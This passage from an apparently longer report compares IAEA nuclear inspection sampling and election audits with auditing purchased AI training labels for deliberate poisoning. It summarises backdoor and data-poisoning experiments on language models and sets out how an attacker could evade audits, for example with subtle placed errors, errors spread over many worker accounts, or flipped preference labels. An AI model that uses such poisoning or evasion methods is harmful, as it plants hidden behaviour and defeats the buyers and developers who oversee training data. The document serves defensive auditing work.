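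A larger store may need hardly any more checks if each item holds less material. In one example from the IAEA's manual, a uranium fuel plant has 12,000 items holding 20 kg each and 47,760 items holding 5 kg each. To detect the diversion of 1,500 kg of uranium, inspectors need 470 checks in the first group and only 475 in the second, because a state would have to empty 300 of the smaller items instead of 75 of the larger ones. Buyers of labels would benefit in the same way if an attacker had to plant more bad labels in a larger batch, but the experiments of 2025 suggest that the number needed hardly grows.

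For the twenty password labels hidden among 100,000 comparisons, the formula requires about 13,900 checks, or roughly 460 hours of work at two minutes a label.

The buyer can use a much smaller sample by working out where the bad labels would have to be. If the attacker wants to harm users of one web framework, and only 2,000 of the prompts mention that framework, the buyer can treat those 2,000 as a separate batch. A sample of 279 then has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of the twenty bad labels. But the buyer has to guess which framework the attacker has chosen, or repeat the check for every topic on which bad advice would be dangerous.

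### Quick tests and precise measurements

A state can also take a little from many items, so that each one looks nearly right. The IAEA therefore distinguishes gross defects (all or most of the declared material is missing), partial defects (some fraction of it remains) and bias defects (only a small part is missing).

Inspectors look for gross defects with quick tests, such as tipping a container to feel whether its weight is about right or using a simple radiation meter. *Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel Ponds* (Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues, 2019) describes viewing devices that pick up the ultraviolet glow of spent fuel from above a storage pool, so that an inspector can distinguish fuel from a dummy.

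These tests miss small losses. If the quick test for the 12,000 uranium containers cannot reveal a loss of less than 20 percent, the state could take 4 kg from each of 375 containers and still collect 1,500 kg. But it would then have tampered with five times as many containers, so the inspectors would need only 96 precise measurements to have a 95 percent chance of including one of them. They combine 470 quick tests with 96 precise measurements, which covers both strategies without 470 laboratory analyses.

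If the state took the 1,500 kg evenly from all 12,000 containers, each would lose 0.6 percent, which may be too little to detect with any single measurement. Inspectors then compare the operator's declared amounts with their own measurements for many items and test whether the average difference is larger than chance would explain. More measurements improve this test only up to a point. If the inspectors' instrument reads slightly high on every item, the average will be wrong by the same amount however many items they measure.

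As with labels, selecting a falsified item is not enough, because the inspector must also recognise it. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) applies the same idea to satellites that might carry banned nuclear weapons, and uses κ for the chance that one inspection recognises a warhead. If inspectors recognise each falsified item independently with probability κ, the sample has to grow:

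n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)) / κ

With ten falsified items among 1,000, lowering κ from 100 to 50 percent raises the required sample from 259 to 518. With κ = 25 percent, even checking all 1,000 items leaves a 5.6 percent chance of recognising none of the ten.

A buyer could screen a large sample of labels with a generalist or a language model and send a smaller sample to a specialist. A generalist might recognise almost every nonsensical answer but only a few of the answers that recommend an outdated hash function, so the buyer should estimate κ separately for each kind of defect it is worried about.

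### An opponent who knows the plan

Mathematicians study these contests as inspection games. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) describes an inspector who wants to deter another party from breaking the rules and, if deterrence fails, to detect the violation quickly and with the highest possible probability. In an inspection game, the other party can manipulate the data (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, *Inspection games*, 2002), whereas an ordinary statistical test assumes that chance alone produces the data.

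Inspectors who always checked the 259 containers nearest the door would be as easy to cheat as a buyer who reads only the top of a file. If they instead draw 259 at random, the chance that they miss all ten containers a state has chosen is about 5 percent, whichever ten it chose and even if it knows the formula, the sample size and the tolerated risk. Only the selection has to stay secret, and the state cannot learn it beforehand because the inspectors make it on arrival.

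The state can also spread the diversion over several groups of items. In one of the manual's examples, it takes 400 kg of uranium from one group, 1,000 kg from another and 100 kg from a third. Its chances of escaping detection in the three groups are 45, 14 and 81 percent, but it has to escape in all of them, and the chance of that is 4.9 percent. Splitting the diversion doesn't help the state, because the inspectors chose each group's sample as if the whole 1,500 kg might be missing from that group.

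The IAEA's statisticians also solved the problem as a game, in which the diverter picks the items least likely to reveal the diversion and the inspector picks the samples that do best against that choice. For the two largest groups, the solution gave sample sizes of 479 and 477, compared with 470 and 475 from the simple formula, so an inspector loses almost nothing by using the formula.

Announcing a plan can even help the inspector. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) models an inspector who announces the procedures in advance, and under reasonable assumptions the other side then complies. A rough calculation shows why. If a cheat gains G when it escapes, loses L when it is caught, and is caught with probability p, cheating is worthwhile only when (1 − p) × G is greater than p × L. To deter cheating, the loss must be more than four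 times the gain at a 20 percent chance of detection, but only about one ninth of the gain at 90 percent.

A 20 percent chance of being caught may deter a vendor that could lose a contract worth millions. A buyer should not rely on deterrence with workers who can open another account under a different name, because they have little to lose.

The timing of inspections also matters. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses an inspector who can make only a few inspections over a longer series of periods, while the other party watches. One application is a series of thefts that together supply enough material for a bomb. Once the inspector has used the last visit, the thief knows that the remaining periods are safe. The IAEA therefore makes some inspections without notice or on randomly chosen dates. At fuel fabrication plants, operators file data as they work, before they know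 whether an inspector is coming.

A buyer with weekly deliveries and time for about one deep audit every six weeks could roll a die each week and audit when it shows a six. The vendor then faces the same one-in-six chance of a deep audit every week, whatever happened the week before. But about a third of six-week contracts would include no deep audit, so the buyer would still need ordinary sampling every week.

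### Counting precincts after an election

Election officials face the same problem when they compare electronic results with paper ballots, and they can calculate D from the result. Aslam, Popa and Rivest consider an opponent who alters the electronic count in just enough precincts (local voting districts) to change the winner. They assume the opponent would move at most 20 percent of the votes in any precinct, because a larger change would look suspicious. Moving 20 percent from one candidate to the other changes the gap between them by 40 percent of that precinct's votes.

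If the winner's margin is 1 percent and there are 400 precincts of equal size, the opponent must have corrupted at least 0.01 × 400 ÷ 0.4, or 10 precincts. Officials then need to recount 103 of the 400 to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of the ten. If the margin were 5 percent, the opponent would need 50 precincts, and recounting 22 would be enough.

Aslam and colleagues use this to criticise laws that require a fixed audit, such as 1 percent of precincts. Recounting 4 of the 400 precincts would find at least one of the ten corrupted ones less than 10 percent of the time. A fixed percentage covers too few precincts in a close election and may cover more than necessary in a landslide.

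They also assume that every recount correctly shows whether someone tampered with a precinct, which they concede is a simplification. Studies of past recounts in New Hampshire found that machine and hand counts typically differ by 0.5 to 1 percent without any fraud. If an opponent made changes of that size in many precincts, they might be mistaken for ordinary counting differences.

### Where labels differ from plutonium

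The IAEA's manual is based on the assumption that a container has a true value. Two inspectors may get slightly different readings from it, but better instruments would bring them closer to that value. In contrast, two experts may disagree about which answer is more helpful even when they have all the facts, and no instrument can resolve their disagreement.

An attacker can take advantage of this. For example, workers who want a model to favour one software company could wait for comparisons in which either reply is defensible and always choose the one that recommends the company's product. A trusted rater who checked all their labels might find nothing clearly wrong, in which case no sample size would help.

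The buyer's best defence here resembles the test for bias defects. It could have trusted raters judge the 400 comparisons that mention the company, without seeing the delivered labels, and then compare how often the raters and the labels favour the company. If the raters did so 50 percent of the time and the labels 62 percent, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. The test works only if the buyer thinks to check that company, and the difference could still reflect the tastes of honest workers.

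Password labels are closer to plutonium, because security engineers agree that an outdated hash is the wrong choice. Even so, one wrong label is weaker evidence of cheating than an empty container that should be full, which gives a nuclear inspector grounds for a serious investigation. A buyer who checks 25,900 labels from a batch with a 1 percent rate of ordinary errors will find about 259 such errors. If the batch also holds ten deliberately placed errors, the sample will contain two or three of those on average. The buyer cannot treat every wrong label as sabotage, so it would have to pick out those two or three from about 260 wrong labels.

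The calculation with κ also overestimates the chance of detecting bad labels, because it assumes that an inspector who misses one falsified item may still recognise the next. A checker who knows nothing about hashing will probably pass every wrong password label. If there is a 50 percent chance that the checker has the right knowledge, the chance of detection can't rise above 50 percent, even if that person reads the whole batch. Adding a checker with different expertise would help more than checking more items.

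Labels also have nothing like the conservation of mass. A state that takes only a fifth of the material in each container has to tamper with five times as many containers to get the same amount, which is why 96 precise measurements were enough. A subtly wrong label may affect a model as much as an obviously wrong one, so an attacker might make the errors harder to see without planting more of them. In that case the buyer would need the specialist to check as many items as the generalist.

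The IAEA can calculate D because it knows roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs. A buyer of labels has no such figure and can only estimate one from experiments in which researchers poisoned training data on purpose.

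## Poisoning experiments set against the audits

Researchers who poison models on purpose have measured how many items an attack needs. Most try to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular input is present. Some succeeded with fewer than 100 poisoned items in 100,000, while others needed about one in twenty. A buyer's usual checks will nearly always miss the smaller attacks. They catch more of the larger ones, although even one wrong label in twenty is hard to notice among preference comparisons.

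### How few items have changed a model

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each model's pre-training text included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. With 250 or more, models of every size produced gibberish after a particular phrase and wrote normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 percent of the largest model's.

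Pre-training text comes mostly from the web, and nobody labels it. The same researchers also tested fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller dataset. This is closer to a buyer's situation, because the items were questions with written answers, much like the demonstrations that vendors sell. In one experiment they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 items and tried to make it switch from English to German on cue. At all three sizes, 50 to 90 poisoned items were enough to make the model switch more than 80 percent of the time.

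That range comes from one model and one harmless behaviour, and because of the cost the researchers ran most of the 100,000-item tests only once. It also depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each item moves the model. In tests with 1,000 items, the number of poisoned items needed was 20 at the highest rate and 90 at the lowest. The size of the dataset mattered much less. A formula fitted to the GPT-3.5 results implies that an attacker needs only about five more poisoned items when the dataset grows from 1,000 to 100,000. The formula puts the total needed between 30 and 40, lower than the tests showed, so it is better evidence of the trend than of the level. The number of poisoned items again mattered more than their share of the dataset when the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests on cue.

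General damage to a model follows a different pattern. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share of the pre-training text and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The loss grew roughly as a power of the corrupted share. A buyer concerned with general quality is therefore right to measure errors as a percentage, as in the military tables.

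Anthropic, which took part in the 250-document study, describes the planted behaviours as simple and low-stakes. It says the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours, and that earlier researchers found it harder to make models write insecure code or bypass their safety training than to make them produce gibberish. The Llama experiment partly addresses this concern, since complying with harmful requests is not low-stakes. But the study did not test a behaviour as specific as recommending an outdated password hash to users of one web framework.

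Anthropic also argues that attackers' main obstacle has been getting access to training data, rather than writing more poisoned items. Data labellers already have some of that access. Souly and colleagues mention that an adversary could infiltrate a contractor, but add that researchers have studied this route less than the poisoning of web pages.

### Preference comparisons have usually taken more

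Training on human feedback at first looked much harder to poison. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, poisoned part of a public set of about 42,500 comparisons to try to make a model give harmful answers whenever a cue was present. Poisoning only 212 comparisons, or 0.5 percent, cut the reward model's accuracy at picking the safer answer from 75 to 44 percent when the cue was present, but the finished assistant still behaved safely. The backdoor survived reinforcement learning only when they poisoned about 5 percent of the comparisons, or 3 percent if the attack covered a single topic. They called training on human feedback "surprisingly robust" and suggested that it tolerates bad labels because annotators already disagree so often.

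The share of the data an attacker must poison depends on how the developer trains the model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the main model on the comparisons themselves. *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) reports planting a backdoor through DPO by poisoning 0.5 percent of the data, and puts the figure for reinforcement learning at 4 percent or more. *SAFER* (2025) cites researchers who manipulated models by flipping 0.3 percent of the preference labels.

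Some attackers might want influence without causing obvious harm. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) added poisoned comparisons, making up 1 to 5 percent of the data, to two public datasets to make a model speak well or badly of particular companies and groups. They succeeded in 18 of 24 cases, and in ten of those the model praised the target in at least 95 percent of its replies. Making the model speak badly of a target was harder.

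Other results are less alarming. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), two models trained with DPO on data with 10 percent poisoned pairs learned to prefer the planted answer in about 99 percent of the poisoned pairs, but the backdoor had limited success on new prompts. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis in which an attacker may have to add many poisoned comparisons.

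Nearly all of these figures are shares, which may not be the right measure. Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested 22 models in *PoisonBench* and found that the effect grew with the poisoned share. But Souly and colleagues point out that earlier studies did not vary the mixture of clean and poisoned data. An attack that needed 5 percent of 42,500 comparisons might therefore need about 2,100 in a dataset of any size. One result from Rando and Tramèr supports using shares. Their attack worked less well when the model trained twice on data with 3 percent poisoned comparisons than when it trained once on data with 5 percent, although it saw more poisoned comparisons in total.

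Some training uses no preference labels. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores answers by a fixed rule, leaves an attacker no bought preferences to corrupt. But if a vendor supplies the rule along with a task, the buyer has to trust the vendor's grader instead of its labels.

### Running the checks on 90 placed errors

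Suppose a vendor delivers 100,000 items, of which 1,000 contain ordinary errors and another 90 are placed errors, the upper end of the range for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The fixed-count formula that nuclear inspectors use gives the chance that a random sample includes at least one of the 90. The last column assumes that raters recognise only one placed error in ten:

| Items checked at random | Hours, at two minutes each | Sample includes a placed error | A rater also recognises one |
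|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 17 | 36% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 33 | 60% | 9% |
| 3,270 | 109 | 95% | 26% |
| 32,700 | 1,090 | almost 100% | 95% |

The military plan for this batch checks 500 items and allows 10 errors. The sample contains none of the 90 placed errors about 64 percent of the time, one 29 percent of the time and two 6 percent of the time. Even if a rater marks those one or two as wrong, the buyer accepts the batch unless ordinary errors bring the total above 10. The placed errors therefore lower the chance of acceptance only from 98.6 to 97.6 percent. The plan allows a few errors because a few careless mistakes do little harm, but the same allowance lets a few placed errors through. A buyer who rejected the batch after a single critical error would catch the attack at most 36 percent of the time.

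Checking about 3,270 items gives a 95 percent chance of drawing at least one placed error. That sample will contain about 33 ordinary errors and only about three placed ones. If raters recognise one placed error in ten, the check will miss the attack 74 percent of the time, and more often if the raters share the same gap in knowledge.

Hidden gold items would rarely expose this attack. If the buyer supplies the items and hides among them 300 gold ones that the attacker cannot identify, there is about a 24 percent chance that at least one of the attacker's 90 deliberate errors falls on a gold item. Ordinary errors would already cause about three wrong answers on the gold items, so a fourth would not stand out.

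Ranking items by how likely they are to be mislabelled does not help much either. An annotator's recent error rate was among the most useful inputs to Apple's error model, so a similar model would put the work of a saboteur who made few other errors near the bottom of the list.

Grouping errors by worker helps only if a few workers placed them. If 200 workers labelled 500 items each and one of them placed all 90 errors, 18 percent of that worker's labels are wrong. A check of five items from each worker then has a 63 percent chance of including at least one of the errors, and the buyer can read more of that worker's labels. If the attacker controls 30 accounts and places three errors from each, no single account looks bad.

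### Items that look right one at a time

How often raters recognise a placed error depends on what the attacker wants. In the language-switching experiment, anyone would notice a German answer to an English question, and a language-detection program could find all 90 poisoned items in seconds. Most reviewers would also object to an answer that helps with a dangerous request. The best evidence that a small number of poisoned items can work therefore comes from items that are easy to recognise, and it does not show that 90 subtle ones would be enough.

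Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, came closer to a subtle attack. They trained two small open models on 20,000 clean items and 600 poisoned ones, whose answers were all real but old-fashioned bird names. When cued, the models answered unrelated questions in a nineteenth-century manner 72 and 77 percent of the time. A random sample of 500 from that dataset would include about 15 poisoned items, but a reviewer who looked up each answer would find a real bird and mark it correct, however large the sample. Someone who read the 15 together might notice that all the names were dated.

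Baumgärtner and colleagues found that their poisoned replies closely resembled the original good ones in wording and meaning. A trusted rater may find nothing wrong with any one of them. The buyer would then have to rely on the test for overall favouritism, which resembles the nuclear inspectors' test for bias defects.

### When an attacker needs a larger share

Rando and Tramèr thought that poisoning 5 percent of the data might be impractical. It should also be easy to detect. At that rate, a batch of 100,000 labels would contain 5,000 wrong ones, and a sample of 500 would contain about 25. If raters recognise them, the batch will almost always fail.

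The table shows whether this reply holds for attacks of different sizes when the batch is the whole dataset. The two acceptance columns are for the plan that allows 10 errors in 500, applied to a batch with 1,000 ordinary errors. The last column is for preference comparisons on which a trusted rater normally agrees with 73 percent of the labels, as in OpenAI's early work.

| Placed errors in 100,000 | Attack that worked at about this size | Accepted if raters recognise all of them | Accepted if raters recognise one in ten | Comparisons needed to notice lower agreement |
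|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | Fine-tuning on demonstrations (Souly and colleagues) | 98% | 99% | about 10 million |
| 500 | DPO (Pathmanathan and colleagues) | 86% | 98% | about 320,000 |
| 1,000 | Praise or criticism of a target (Baumgärtner and colleagues) | 58% | 97% | about 80,000 |
| 5,000 | Reinforcement learning from human feedback (Rando and Tramèr) | under 0.1% | 86% | about 3,200 |

The reply is right for labels with a clear answer that raters can judge. It is much weaker for preferences. If a rater agrees with an honest label with probability a, the rater agrees with a flipped one with probability 1 − a. When a fraction f of the labels is flipped, overall agreement is

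a − f × (2a − 1)

With a = 0.73 and f = 0.05, agreement falls 2.3 points, from 73 to 70.7 percent. A sample of 500 comparisons has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the drop would not show. The buyer needs a little over 3,200 comparisons to have a 90 percent chance of detecting it, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm.

Even this assumes the buyer knows what agreement an honest batch would have. If the buyer has to measure that on an earlier batch, it needs about 6,500 comparisons from each batch. A two-point fall could also just mean that the newer comparisons were harder.

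The comparisons that Rando and Tramèr poisoned came from the Anthropic project in which researchers and crowd workers agreed about 63 percent of the time. At that rate, flipping 5 percent of the labels lowers agreement by only 1.3 points, and a buyer would have to check about 12,000 comparisons to notice. The buyer can check far fewer by choosing prompts on which careful people rarely disagree. If raters normally agreed with 95 percent of the labels on a set of dangerous requests, flipping 5 percent of them would lower agreement to 90.5 percent, and about 270 comparisons would be enough.

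If an attacker has to flip a fixed share of all the comparisons a buyer trains on, the attack is harder when the buyer has many batches. Meta bought more than a million comparisons for Llama 2. Five percent of a million is 50,000, so an attacker with access to a single batch of 100,000 would have to flip half of it, and the batch's agreement with the trusted raters would fall to 50 percent, the level expected by chance. If 2,100 flipped comparisons are enough whatever the total, the attacker could flip them all in that batch and lower agreement by about one point. No experiment has yet settled which assumption is closer to the truth for preference data, and a buyer's risk depends heavily on the answer.

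### Screening every item

A sample can easily miss 90 items, so the buyer may prefer to have a language model check all 100,000. A model that wrongly flags 3 percent of the sound labels, a good rate by published standards, would flag about 3,000 of them. If it also caught all 90 placed errors, a specialist could find them by reading about 3,090 items, whereas a random sample of that size would contain about three. But the model can fail in the same way as human raters, by accepting a bird name or a plausible security answer as correct.

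Another kind of screen examines an item's effect on the model instead of its text. For each fine-tuning item, *GradSentry* (2026) calculates the change that training on it would make to the model and measures how widely that change is spread. The changes from poisoned items were more widely spread than those from clean ones, and the researchers report that the method works across several types of attack and when only a small share of the data is poisoned. They tested it on supervised fine-tuning, so the results cover demonstrations but not preference comparisons.

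Such screens can leave many poisoned images in the data. In one test with 250 poisoned images, *SAGE* (2026) removed an average of 126 of them, along with about 61 good images. A competing method caught 87 poisoned images but removed about 40,000 images in total.

*SAGE* starts from a few images that the user already knows are poisoned. Against some attacks, two such images were enough to find most of the other poisoned images. If something similar works for text, a rater who recognises two of the password labels could help the buyer find many of the rest.

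A screen can stop an attack without finding every poisoned item. In the pre-training experiments 250 documents worked and 100 did not, so removing 60 percent of the 250 would probably have stopped the attack. An attacker who expects a screen can plant more items, but a random sample is then more likely to include some of them.

### Testing the trained model

Ordinary tests of a trained model rarely reveal a backdoor. Rando and Tramèr's reward models stayed as accurate on clean comparisons even with 10 percent of the data poisoned. Comparing models trained with and without poisoned data can even make the poisoned data look better. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Llama on 1,000 items that included 100 poisoned ones, and another on 1,000 clean items. On a test of only 100 easy science questions, the poisoned copy scored 75 percent and the clean copy 50 percent, both well below the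 original model's 95 percent. A buyer who chose between the datasets on these scores would have kept the poisoned one. The researchers suspect the poisoned copy did better because its dataset was more varied.

A quick trial on the vendor's data alone can also mislead. In another of Clarke and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on 5,000 poisoned items never showed the planted behaviour, which was again answering in German. After training on those items plus 100,000 clean ones, it answered in German on cue 72 percent of the time. A buyer should therefore test a delivery mixed with the other data it plans to use, as an ablation does, and the tests must still include the cue.

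Some researchers search for the planted behaviour directly. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) found the right task in 56 of 108 poisoned models and wrongly flagged one of 30 clean ones. It did worst when the attacker used the least poison, finding the task in 11 of 36 models at a poisoning budget of 10, compared with 22 and 23 of 36 at budgets of 30 and 50. When given the task to examine, the method detected 64 of the poisoned models, including 49 of the 53 in which the attack worked at least 60 percent of the time, so most of the models it missed were ones in which the attack worked less often than that.

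In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), AI agents had access to the dataset and to the model before and after fine-tuning. They caught half of the harmful fine-tuning jobs at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, and the researchers concede that attackers can still often evade them. *ToxScreen* (2026) tests methods for recovering the cue from a model when the training data is unavailable. Some of its poisoned models also scored unusually on tests of truthfulness, and models became easier to talk into breaking their rules in general, so an odd score on an unrelated test may be a reason to look further.

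Further training can weaken a backdoor that nobody has found. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned items at the start of fine-tuning, training on about 100,000 clean items afterwards reduced the attack's success almost to zero. This suggests training on a vendor's data first and the buyer's own trusted data last, although the result comes from one small model. Souly and colleagues also used about 100 corrective examples to cut the success of the language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30 percent. But those examples targeted the switch to German, and a buyer who had not found the backdoor would not know what to correct.

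Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the items before the defender inspects the data and the trained model. The defender loses that advantage if it discards the data. A buyer that stores every delivered batch, with the worker codes and the raters' notes, can search the batches again if a model starts giving bad security advice, and by then the buyer knows which topic to search for.
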